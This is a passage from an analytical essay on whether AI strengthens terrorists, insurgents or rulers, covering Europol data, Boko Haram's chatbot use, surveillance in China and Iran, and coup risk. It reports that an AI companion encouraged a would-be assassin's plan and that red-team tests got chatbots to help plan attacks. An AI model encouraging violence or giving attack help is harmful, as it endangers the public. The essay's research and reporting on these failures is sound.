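| Jihadist attacks | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| Right-wing attacks | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Left-wing and anarchist attacks | 32 | 21 | 12 |
| Arrests | 426 | 449 | 486 |

The fall in attacks since 2023 is partly due to that year's total including attacks from earlier years. Of the 70 separatist attacks in France counted for 2023, 26 took place in 2021 and 2022. The rise in arrests is also hard to interpret, because the number of arrests depends on how hard the police were looking.

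Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025), which covers 2024, gave a more alarming account of AI. Europol said the use of generative AI for propaganda and hate speech had reached "unprecedented levels, especially in the right-wing scene". The public had hardly any such software before 2022, so almost any widespread use would have been unprecedented.

The 2026 edition lists more uses of AI but describes them in milder terms. Much of the AI-made material was hate speech that is offensive but legal. Europol saw a "gradual increase" in AI propaganda among jihadists, who want a state governed by their own reading of Islamic law, and thought the young age of people in the scene might explain it. Left-wing and anarchist extremists disagreed about whether to use AI at all. Europol also reports that extremists used chatbots to boost recruitment and AI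 applications for preliminary research before attacks, but it gives no numbers for either. It describes more than 30 individual cases without mentioning AI in any of them.

If AI propaganda strongly increased violence, right-wing attacks should have risen after 2024. They rose from one to five, including four that the authorities foiled, while right-wing arrests fell from 47 to 43. These numbers are too small to show whether AI propaganda had that effect.

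Jihadist attacks did not become more sophisticated either. The attackers used knives in eight of the nine completed attacks in 2025 and a car in the other, in Munich. The number of people injured rose from 18 to 81, but the Munich driver injured 57 of them.

### The sceptics' argument

These figures fit the view of sceptical terrorism researchers, who argued in May 2026 that AI had made terrorists somewhat more efficient without giving them important new abilities. In their view, terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Terrorists turned to knives and vehicles while political leaders warned of terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction in the 2000s and, later, of devastating cyberattacks. They have adopted new technology early mainly when it helped them reach an audience, as newspapers, television and social media did.

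Sceptics accept that a chatbot can speed up research on a target, but argue that most of what it finds was already online and that some of its answers are made up. They also accept that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but argue that everyone else can now produce more material too, so extremists have to compete harder for attention.

Sceptics most doubt the idea of automated radicalisation, in which a machine leads someone to support violence without any human recruiter. People usually become extremists through a messy process involving friends, family, grievances and chance. Chatbots have changed people's opinions in experiments, but mostly about ordinary politics and among paid volunteers. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has warned that chatbots could radicalise people. An article published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questioned how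 much evidence supported his warning.

Broekaert and Clarke, who have written about Islamic State and AI, say that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are inexpensive, simple to use and easy to buy. A chatbot on a phone fits that description, which weakens the sceptics' argument about cheap tools. Their reasoning suggests that terrorists will adopt AI widely, though mainly for ordinary tasks.

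### When followers notice the machine

Extremist groups also take risks when they use AI. In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) accept that AI lets a few people produce more propaganda in more languages, with fewer skilled writers and designers. The quality can also be high. When Baele and a colleague trained an older language model on extremist writing, academic experts could not tell its output from the genuine texts.

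A group that passes off AI-made material as its own thinking may lose its authority if followers find out, a risk Baele and Brace call "legitimacy hazard". This matters most to movements that depend on religious scholarship, because believers who follow a cleric's rulings would object if they learned that software wrote them.

The other risk, "authenticity depletion", builds gradually. A group that relies too heavily on AI-generated material starts to seem inauthentic, and may lose followers to rivals that seem more genuine. This can happen even if nobody in the movement cares about scholarship and the group never hid its use of AI.

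Supporters of the Islamist preacher Muhammad Qasim circulated deepfakes in which well-known Islamic scholars endorsed him as the Mahdi, a redeemer in Islamic tradition. The campaign's three main hashtags had more than 540 million views on TikTok. Baele and Brace think such a strategy reduces a movement's legitimacy and authenticity, but they don't measure how many followers Qasim lost, if any.

If their argument is right, groups that need religious authority should use AI less than groups that don't, and should keep it away from their most important texts. Europol's observations fit this fairly well. In 2024 it singled out the right-wing scene, where anonymous memes matter more than scholarship, for its use of AI. In 2025 Islamic State's official output stayed low while sympathisers, many of them young, made more and more videos of their own.

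Europol also reports that the output of Al-Azaim, the most prominent media outlet supporting Islamic State, fell sharply after police arrested one of its core members. If AI could easily have replaced a skilled propagandist in 2025, the arrest should have had less effect.

Some audiences don't mind fakes, though. Many of the AI images that far-right accounts spread during the Dublin riots of November 2023 were obviously artificial and were meant to glamorise the rioters. Like the songs about Captain Traoré, they could influence even people who knew they were AI-generated. Using fakes is probably a serious hazard for a group that claims to speak for God, but only a slight one for a group that wants to make rioting look exciting.

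### From wanting to being able

Many people who want to commit political violence don't know how. Europol found that jihadists kept discussing complex attacks in 2025 but that inexperience and a lack of contacts held them back. If a chatbot can stand in for an experienced adviser, more of them might succeed.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in five people who seriously want to carry out a complex attack has the knowledge to do so. A quarter of those can get the materials, and half of those avoid the police. Then 2.5% of the original group reach the point of attacking. If chatbots raised the share with the knowledge to three in five, the figure would triple to 7.5%.

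But a conversation with a chatbot leaves a record. In September 2025, internet searches by two young men in Belgium led to their detection before they could attack a public figure. If using a chatbot cut the share who avoid the police from half to a third, the figure in the example would fall from 7.5% to 5%.

A chatbot adds almost nothing to a knife attack, because nearly everyone already knows how to carry one out. Most attacks are simple, so AI could be making complex attacks easier for people who want to commit them without much effect on Europol's totals.

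### Boko Haram's questions

The best evidence that AI helps an organised group comes from north-east Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, published a study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency that has killed more than 35,000 people. Both of Boko Haram's main factions used AI for weapons support, planning, security and reviews of past operations, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

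Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that Boko Haram began using AI as early as 2023, with help from foreign instructors, and set up special units that put fighters' questions to chatbots. A former fighter quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) explained why: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

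The study has serious limits, which Juelich acknowledges. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reports that the study contains no technical records linking the group to any AI company's systems and that many of its claims can't be checked. The study shows that former members believed AI made them more effective, but Juelich cautions that it can't establish whether they were right. For example, one man credited AI with better planning after an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, but losses that heavy gave commanders good reason to change their plans anyway.

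Still, it is hard to see why so many former members would describe the same kind of use if it hadn't happened. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews supported his own research. He thinks AI is a "force multiplier" that is more likely to improve what groups can already do than to produce new kinds of attack. Sceptics similarly see the gains as gains in efficiency, but efficiency is more worrying in a group with commanders and weapons than in a lone teenager. According to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, went much further and compared AI to "digital nuclear weapons", but nothing reported from the interviews supports that comparison.

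### Has the evidence gone out of date?

The sceptics relied mainly on research from 2025 or earlier, and Europol's figures stop at the end of 2025, so neither can show what the stronger models of 2026 have changed. The sceptics' view that jihadists had little operational need for AI dates from May 2026, two months before Juelich's study appeared.

Recent tests show that safeguards often fail. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorist activity online, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real cases. About 32% of the requests produced usable information, DW reports. US federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan attacks (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). These tests don't measure whether a frightened, inexperienced person could act on what a chatbot says.

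The number of real cases is also growing. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*). Organised groups have used AI too. Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used a chatbot for research before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 (reported in McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*).

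A count of AI-assisted plots can mislead. If two thirds of young people use chatbots, then about two thirds of young plotters will have used one, even if it made no difference to any of them. Most plots involve maps and search engines for the same reason. A better test would be to compare similar plots with and without AI and see which got further.

The evidence against the sceptics is also getting old. Modern Ghana reports that Juelich's interviews ended in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner and Premium Times say they continued into 2026. Either way, the fighters were mostly describing models weaker than today's, so the sceptics' claim that terrorists can't do much with AI is the one most likely to be out of date. Their claim that people become extremists through other people depends much less on how good the models are.

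### Three people and their chatbots

Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Earlier that month he had created an AI companion called Sarai, which he treated as a girlfriend and exchanged thousands of messages with. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it encouraged him when he described his plan. He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

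Sarai gave Chail approval and company, but it didn't give him the idea. He had already applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family, and he said he wanted revenge for a British massacre of Indians in 1919. He was also mentally ill, though the judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic.

No one can know whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai. The chatbot did not argue with him or call the police, as a friend who heard the plan might have. No extremist group had designed it to recruit him, and it was primitive by today's standards. Even a chatbot with little skill at persuasion may be dangerous to someone who has already decided to attack.

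In a Sydney case, a boy known in court as RK had just turned 14 when he began looking into possible attacks in 2024. According to Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI*, he moved from historical videos on TikTok to violent material and then to online discussions with people he wanted to impress. He said propaganda had "brainwashed" him. He used a chatbot for research, asking it about a convicted terrorist and security at public places.

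The boy pleaded guilty, and in November 2026 the court gave him a three-year community order. The judge noted that he had no concrete plans and had obtained no materials. The chatbot answered some of his questions, but he found instructions elsewhere. The people he wanted to impress seem to have mattered more to his radicalisation than the chatbot did.

Mohamed Mohamoud, a 22-year-old from Bristol, went on trial in August 2026 accused of trying to join Islamic State in Somalia. He denied the charge. According to Axadle's *Man on trial in UK over alleged bid to join Islamic State*, prosecutors said he travelled there in January 2025, couldn't find anyone to take him to the fighters and told a chatbot he wanted to "join the Mujahideen". The Daily Mail reported that, according to the prosecution, he had been in touch with an alleged recruiter on TikTok before he used any chatbot.

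The prosecution also said that Islamic State now uses chatbots, alongside contact with real members, to screen people who want to join. If this is right, it is one of the few known cases of an extremist group using a chatbot in recruitment. But a police witness described a program that gave automated replies after a user typed a set command. Europol distinguishes simple bots, which have a limited set of prepared answers, from chatbots built on language models, and the witness's description could fit either.

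The program, whatever it was, couldn't get Mohamoud to the fighters. Somali forces had blocked the roads, and his contacts allegedly told him he couldn't reach the group's bases. The contacts offered him a supporting role instead, but he turned it down and flew home.

### From lone attacks to an uprising

Lone actors carried out 20 of the 24 jihadist attacks recorded in the EU in 2024 (Riehle 2025, in *Europol TE-SAT 2025*). Such attacks can kill people and frighten a country, but they don't threaten to overthrow its government. If chatbots separately encourage ten people to use violence, those people still act alone. An armed uprising needs members who trust one another and follow orders, territory where they can live and train, and money to support them for months or years.

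Of the things an extremist group needs, trust seems to be the one AI is least able to supply. Europol found that jihadist networks that formed online still met in person to discuss attack plans or travel. A person who joins a conspiracy gives the others the power to send him to prison, so he wants to know who they are. AI that can pass for a person makes this harder, because a sympathetic stranger in a chat might be a police officer or a machine. AI can also be used to exploit existing trust, as in the operation linked to the Iranian group MEK, where an AI agent posed as an activist to his own contacts. Once people know this happens, they have more reason to trust only those they have met.

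AI can help a little more with discipline. It can write training material and answer a recruit's questions at any hour, and Boko Haram's special units apparently gave its fighters similar help. But it can't stop a frightened fighter from deserting. The 27 former members Juelich interviewed had left the group even though, by their own account, it used AI a great deal.

AI is more promising for extremists as a way to raise money. It can translate appeals for donations and help with fraud, which some extremists already use to raise funds. This hardly matters for a lone attack, which costs very little, but an insurgency needs a steady income. Europol describes how the PKK, a Kurdish armed movement that announced in May 2025 that it would dissolve, raised money in Europe through annual campaigns, membership fees, events and coerced contributions. A chatbot can write letters asking for contributions,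 but coercing people who refuse requires a visit from someone they know and fear.

Gaining territory depends mostly on fighters, weapons and the weakness of the state. Islamic State's branch in the Sahel gained land and members in 2025, and Europol doesn't mention AI as a reason. Better planning with AI might help such a group win more battles, but it wouldn't help someone like Mohamoud, who allegedly wanted to join an insurgency and couldn't get past the roadblocks.

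AI is therefore likely to help existing armed groups more than it helps anyone start a new one. Boko Haram already had fighters, weapons and commanders who could order people to act on a chatbot's advice. The boy in Sydney could ask similar questions, but he had nobody to act on the answers.

AI could also contribute to coups by making insurgents better at killing soldiers. Heavy losses could give an angry army a reason to turn on its government, even if the insurgents never come near the capital. The mutineers in Niger came largely from units that jihadists had hit hard, though nobody has reported that AI contributed to those losses.

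## Does AI surveillance protect rulers from being overthrown?

Governments have used AI to watch their citizens on a far larger scale than plotters or extremists have used it against governments. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people. If software can find the people who would start an uprising, a ruler may be able to stop it before a crowd forms.

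### How surveillance could stop an uprising early

Face recognition compares faces on camera with stored photographs. Police can use it to identify people in footage of a crowd and arrest them a week later, which removes much of the safety that protesters find in numbers. People are therefore likely to wait for a larger crowd before they join a protest.

Message filtering keeps people from learning that others share their anger. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping, China's leader, and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong activist Law (2026), describes a man who then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The message vanished from the man's phone and never reached the colleague. Thousands of people may have thought of the same joke, but a filter like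 this stops the joke from becoming common knowledge.

Risk scoring systems score each person or message on how likely it is to mean trouble, and officials investigate everything above a chosen cut-off. This is the most ambitious kind of surveillance because it is meant to find people the police don't yet suspect. Leaked material that Law cites shows Chinese exporters selling systems that score internet users' behaviour and pass the suspicious users to human analysts.

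These tools become more useful when a government merges its records, because officials can then link a face to a name, a phone and a list of friends. Weber reports that Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei (109 million people in total) were the first Chinese regions to share such data across provincial borders, followed by Shanghai and its two neighbouring provinces (174 million). Police can also use language models to search footage from hundreds of thousands of cameras for a description such as "a person in a green hoodie".

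Detaining even one person can make a protest much smaller. Suppose the police detain one person at random from the earlier crowd of a hundred, whose participation thresholds run from 0 to 99. The protest stops growing when it reaches the gap that person leaves, so on average only about 50 people come out. But that crowd is unusually fragile, because only one person has each threshold. If two people had each threshold from 0 to 49, detaining any one of them would still leave 99 protesters.

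### Face recognition in Chinese cities

The best statistical evidence that surveillance works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads local police to buy face recognition, and whether those purchases then reduce unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that public security agencies had awarded to face recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

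The police responded to unrest by buying more face recognition technology and more cameras. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of the new hires desk jobs.

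It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy the most face recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which the police can't control. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local weather affects whether it also breaks out in a particular place. The researchers could therefore check whether the same favourable weather for protest led to less unrest where the police already had more face recognition.

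Police purchases of face recognition software reduced the effect of weather on unrest. Where past purchases were average, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where purchases were one standard deviation above average, the same change in weather raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. The rise was only about 0.34 where police had made similarly large combined purchases of face recognition and cameras. Cameras without the software made no difference, presumably because nobody can watch them all.

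Good local government doesn't seem to explain the result. A well-run government might both buy new technology and have fewer protests, but face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. Past unrest doesn't seem to explain the result either, because places with more of it did not respond differently to the weather.

The main estimate is not very precise. The one-quarter reduction is statistically significant by the usual test in two of the four versions of the analysis and falls just short in the other two. The average prefecture had 2.4 events every three months, but the standard deviation was 18.5, so a few prefectures had far more and may have heavily influenced the result. The count also depends on news reports from a country that censors its press, although Beraja and colleagues argue that the authorities usually don't censor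 reports of local unrest.

Most of these events were also far from attempts to overthrow anyone. A town's demand for compensation and a threat to boycott a company both count as unrest. The 2023 study by Beraja and colleagues supports a narrow claim, that Chinese police with face recognition had fewer local incidents up to 2020. The researchers say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

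Other rulers can buy the same surveillance tools. Companies that won a police contract after a period of local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Ten plotters in a million

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI is much worse at finding opponents whom the police don't already know about. They call the problem "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If officials set a low cut-off for suspicion, they flag many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but a high cut-off makes them miss real opponents.

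Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are plotting against the ruler. It flags 99% of plotters and clears 99% of everyone else. It will probably flag all ten plotters, but it will also flag about 10,000 other people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a plotter.

Officials can move the cut-off, as in this table. The second row is the example above, and the rates in the other rows are invented.

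| Cut-off | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 10 of 10 | 50,000 (5%) | 1 in 5,000 |
| Low | about 10 of 10 | 10,000 (1%) | 1 in 1,000 |
| High | 5 of 10 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 200 |
| Very high | 2 of 10 | 100 (0.01%) | 1 in 50 |

With the highest cut-off, a small police department could question everyone on the list, but eight plotters would remain free. With the second-lowest cut-off, a hundred officers each checking one name a day would need a hundred days, and a coup or an uprising could be over by then.

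Officers under pressure may also skip checking an AI system's results. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), compares six AI systems that governments or police forces have used. One is Lavender, which the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza as targets. About 10% of the identifications were wrong, and analysts were supposed to review each name. According to press investigations the paper cites, they spent about 20 seconds on each and checked only that the target was male.

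False positives can also make an uprising more likely. If the police arrest people who stay at home, safety is no longer a reason to stay there. Citizens, like the provincial officer, have more reason to change sides when staying loyal leaves them worse off.

### How repression spoils the data

Another problem with censorship software is that it learns from what people write, and people who fear punishment hide their opinions. The software therefore has few examples of the opinions it is supposed to catch. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4% of 523 respondents admitted to some self-censorship.

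Yang took a model that a Chinese company uses to judge how politically sensitive posts are and tested it on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The model became less accurate as repression increased, especially in political crises. Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that Yang barely improved the model by adding large amounts of censored text. Adding uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese speakers helped significantly, which means that China's censors benefit from free speech in other countries.

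Law thinks the foreign data helps less, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. He says the improvement doesn't make up for the damage repression does to the data. Both accounts could be right if foreign posts repair part of the damage.

AI that monitors speech can miss statements unlike those it was trained on, and this weakness matters most when a ruler most needs the software. *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* cites the political scientist Molly Roberts, who said that in a crisis people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves, which the model has never seen. In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a text filter to detect.

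This is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Current language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from outside China, and can often understand new jokes. But they still sometimes censor harmless conversations. Jennifer Pan, a specialist in Chinese political communication, told Truex that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek deleted her whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall because Mao Zedong had come up.

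### Could a ruler escape the dilemma?

More computing power can't change the number of plotters, but better models can make fewer mistakes in identifying them, particularly if they combine different kinds of evidence. Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events is therefore too strong.

If the police run the 10,010 flagged people through a second system that is equally accurate but uses unrelated evidence, such as payments instead of messages, only about 100 innocent people remain flagged. A third such system leaves about one innocent person and still nearly ten plotters, few enough for the police to arrest in a morning.

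The calculation assumes that the three systems make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. A student's messages, movements and payments may all look unusual because the student has just moved to a new city. If each new system repeats half of the previous one's mistakes, 5,000 innocent people are still flagged after the second and 2,500 after the third. Careful plotters will also try to look ordinary in every record. So the value of better models depends on whether plotters leave traces that innocent people don't, and nobody has published a test of this on real plotters.

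A ruler may also be willing to punish many innocent people. Police in Xinjiang, a region in western China, use a platform called IJOP to combine medical, location and communications data about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The cameras that feed it are advanced, but Sania and colleagues report that detentions were based on simple rules, and that some of the supposed signs of criminality were arbitrary, such as changes in facial expression. The authorities still detained people on a mass scale. In the example of a million people, the ruler could stop the plot by detaining everybody on the list, which is 1% of the population.

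Preventive repression is easier to use against a minority than against people the ruler depends on, such as soldiers' families. It is also expensive. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan (about $200 billion) on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget. The calibration dilemma therefore makes preventive repression harder but not impossible, and a rich government that faces little organised opposition can do more of it.

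Police also have much better odds of picking out the right people after a protest. If they have footage of 1,000 people at an illegal march, everyone in it is someone they want, and they only need names. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at this kind of identification. That may be why the Chinese police in Beraja and colleagues' data got results from face recognition, since identifying and tracking people who have already protested doesn't require predicting who will rebel.

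### Henan's red codes

During the Covid pandemic, Chinese phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red health code. A red code could keep someone off a train or confined to their home. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest.

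Anastasopoulos and Lian use the case to show how such systems lose the public's trust, but it is poor evidence for their dilemma. Officials meant to stop these particular people and evidently knew who they were, so the red codes were not a statistical error. The codes also didn't require advanced AI. The case shows that officials with access to merged records can immobilise a known group without sending police. Their success was limited, since a protest over the frozen accounts still took place that July and ended in violence.

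Bigger protests followed in November 2022, after ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many Chinese people blamed the lockdown there. Thousands protested in several cities. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". But people were angry mainly about the lockdowns and the fire, and would have been even if the software had never made a mistake. The episode is better evidence that a huge camera network can't always stop a crowd when people in many cities get angry at once.

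Another case, from 2024, supports this. Tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many waving the national flag. Weber reports that the authorities were shocked even though they had watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones. Risk scores would not have flagged a student on a rented bicycle, and the crowd worried officials only because of its size.

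### Iran, January 2026

After the protests of 2022, Iran installed street cameras that use AI to detect women breaking the rules on covering their hair. The cameras did not prevent the uprising that began on 28 December 2025 with protests against an economic collapse. A UN fact-finding mission found that it reached all 31 provinces and more than 200 cities (in Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026)). Anastasopoulos and Lian put the number of protesters in the millions, but Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) puts it in the tens of thousands. In one verified video, a man climbs a post and hits a camera while a large crowd cheers (The Indian Express' *Bodies piled up in hospitals, shots fired during protests* (2026)).

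The government survived by killing people. Security forces fired into crowds from rooftops, mostly on 8 and 9 January. On the 8th the government also cut off the internet and kept the shutdown in place for more than five months, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). The shutdown deprived the government of much of the information it relied on getting from people's messages, so it evidently thought it more urgent to keep protesters from organising and the killings from becoming known.

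Estimates of the number killed in Iran's crackdown on the January protests differ more than tenfold. The government put the toll at 3,117 (TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say*, 2026). Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, had identified more than 4,200 victims by September and called this a minimum (Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*). HRANA, a group in the United States, had counted more than 6,400 dead protesters by February, with over 11,000 further deaths under review (ABC News' *1 month after Iran regime's deadliest crackdown, the death toll mounts*). At the end of January, Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) gave 6,479 confirmed deaths and 17,091 under review.

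Anastasopoulos and Lian think the death toll may have passed 30,000, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* mentions unattributed estimates of 35,000 to 40,000. The highest figures have the weakest sourcing. The lists of identified victims are almost certainly incomplete, because the blackout and threats against families made deaths hard to document. The UN mission could not determine how many people died but had strong grounds to believe that the number was significantly higher than the government's figure.

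The uprising in Iran shows that cameras can't reliably keep people at home. Cameras may still have had an effect, since nobody knows whether Iranians would have risen up earlier without them. Being filmed also matters less to people in a very large crowd if they think the government will fall or that the police can't arrest everyone.

The Iranian authorities have since arrested tens of thousands of people, and executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests between March and August. Many Iranians told Reuters that people tempted to protest again are paralysed with fear. Identifying protesters clearly helps a government at this stage, but how much face recognition contributed is uncertain. The authorities also used much older methods, such as watching hospitals for wounded protesters and threatening relatives. From 28 February, Iran was also at war with the United States and Israel,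 which makes it harder to tell what has kept people from protesting.

The government survived in January because its forces obeyed orders to shoot. President Rajoelina of Madagascar lost power after an army unit refused to shoot. Better cameras would only have helped him identify the people in the square, and monitoring the army is a different task from monitoring the public.

### When the ruler already has the names

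A leader who attempts a self-coup can mostly avoid the calibration dilemma. The people who could block it are judges, legislators, election officials, journalists and opposition politicians, and the leader already knows who most of them are. If there are 500 of them, a system that locates people correctly 99% of the time would get about five wrong, few enough for the police to correct by telephone.

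The leader could use face recognition to find a politician in hiding, and merged records to find out who met a journalist before a damaging story came out. Private messages might contain material for blackmailing a judge. On the day of the power grab, a message filter could hold back news of a court ruling against the leader. Judges and legislators who expected all this might give in beforehand, and the leader might then not need to do anything obviously illegal.

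The closest real example in the comparison by Sania and colleagues comes from Moscow. The city introduced Sfera, a face recognition system in its metro, as a convenient way to pay. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them just before major holidays, before any protest had begun. The police were looking for people they already knew, as they would in a self-coup, but these were ordinary protesters, and Russia's courts and parliament no longer restrained the president.

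Democracies have similar tools. The American company Flock Safety runs number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 communities, and the businesses and homeowners' associations that buy them own the data. Police have to record a reason for searching the data, but investigators found many of the reasons too vague to check. Sania and colleagues cite a report about a Texas officer who searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. An officer could search for a judge's car in the same way.

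In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live face recognition, and operators have wide discretion over when to use it. Amsterdam tested software called SlimmeCheck for detecting welfare fraud, but dropped it after finding that it wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often and did worse than the existing method. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. Israel has reportedly stopped using Lavender, and the other four are expanding.

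The six cases that Sania and colleagues compared show that the features a leader would need for a self-coup, such as merged records and checks that officials can ignore, exist in democracies as well as autocracies. None of the cases is itself a self-coup, and the researchers did not measure whether any of the systems helped a leader stay in power. Because the cases were hand-picked, they also can't show how common such systems are.

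Thousands of separate owners hold the American number-plate data, while the Russian and Chinese systems are under central control. An American president could not get all the data by ordering one department to hand it over. But federal agencies have already used informal arrangements with local police to get number-plate data despite state laws, so scattered ownership protects people less than it seems to.

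## Are established democracies safer than fragile states?

Soldiers have overthrown governments much more often in poor, unstable countries than in rich democracies. Sayed (2025), in *The Military Junta Obsession*, counts 492 coup attempts worldwide since the 1950s. Of these, 220 took place in Africa, where 45 of the 54 countries have had at least one. AI could weaken some of the protections rich democracies have against coups, but not all of them.

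### What predicts a coup

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and each study tends to test its preferred cause alongside a different set of others. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 of the proposed causes on monthly data for 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. It ran more than three million statistical models, each with a different combination of factors, to find those whose link with coups stayed in the same direction almost regardless of which other factors were included.

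Slow economic growth, an earlier coup, and signs of instability such as strikes, purges and government crises all passed this test. Coups were also more common where governments repressed their citizens, where property rights were insecure and where few neighbouring countries were democracies. Civil war mattered only in the models that compared each country with itself over time.

Poverty and dictatorship, which most people would probably think of first, did not pass this strict test. Neither did coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to make it harder for their own forces to overthrow them, such as splitting the army into separate units. Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing the test doesn't prove that a factor has no effect, and that their results are correlations. Poor countries are more likely to have slumps, strikes and a history of coups, so poverty explains less once a model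 includes those.

A student project at the London School of Economics found that over 90% of coups took place under non-democracies. Hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian rule, were the most vulnerable. The 90% figure makes democracies look safer than they are, because there were fewer of them for much of the period. If two thirds of countries were non-democracies, they would have had coups at about 4.5 times the rate of democracies, rather than nine times. Gassebner and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bell, which found that democracy affects whether coups succeed more than whether anyone attempts them.

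### Which protections AI could weaken

A typical rich democracy has several of these protections at once. It has had no recent coup, its neighbours are mostly democracies, and its officers have secure careers to lose. Each officer also expects nearly all the others to refuse. In the earlier example, an officer joined only if a coup had at least a two-thirds chance of success, and in Denmark or Canada that chance looks close to zero.

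AI can't change Denmark's coup history or its neighbours. It might raise or lower economic growth, but nobody can say which with much confidence. Networks of fake accounts could in principle add to unrest, though there is little evidence so far that they bring people out to protest. A faked message or recording might confuse officers for an hour or two about what their colleagues are doing, but those colleagues' refusal to join a coup would still matter unless machines could do their work.

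People's agreement about who won an election is easier to damage. If it breaks down, a president who lost could refuse to leave office. The research on coup predictors doesn't cover this danger, because Gassebner and colleagues use Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which leaves out self-coups. A country can therefore look very safe in that research and still be at risk of one.

### Fragile states: easier to deceive, harder to reach

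A false report of a coup is more believable where coups are common. Suppose, as before, that a convincing fake appears on one day in 1,000 and that an officer has a 90% chance of seeing a video of any real coup. Sayed counts four coup attempts in Mali in the past decade, or about one every 900 days. If an officer there saw a video of a coup, the chance that it was real would be about 50%. In a country with one attempt every 50 years, the chance would be about 5%.

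The officer in Mali may also have fewer places to check. Sudan and Nigeria have careful fact-checkers, but not many of them. Platforms put less effort into countries that earn them little. In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed documents showing that 87% of the hours the company budgeted for classifying misinformation went to the United States, although only about a tenth of its daily users lived in North America. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked elsewhere.

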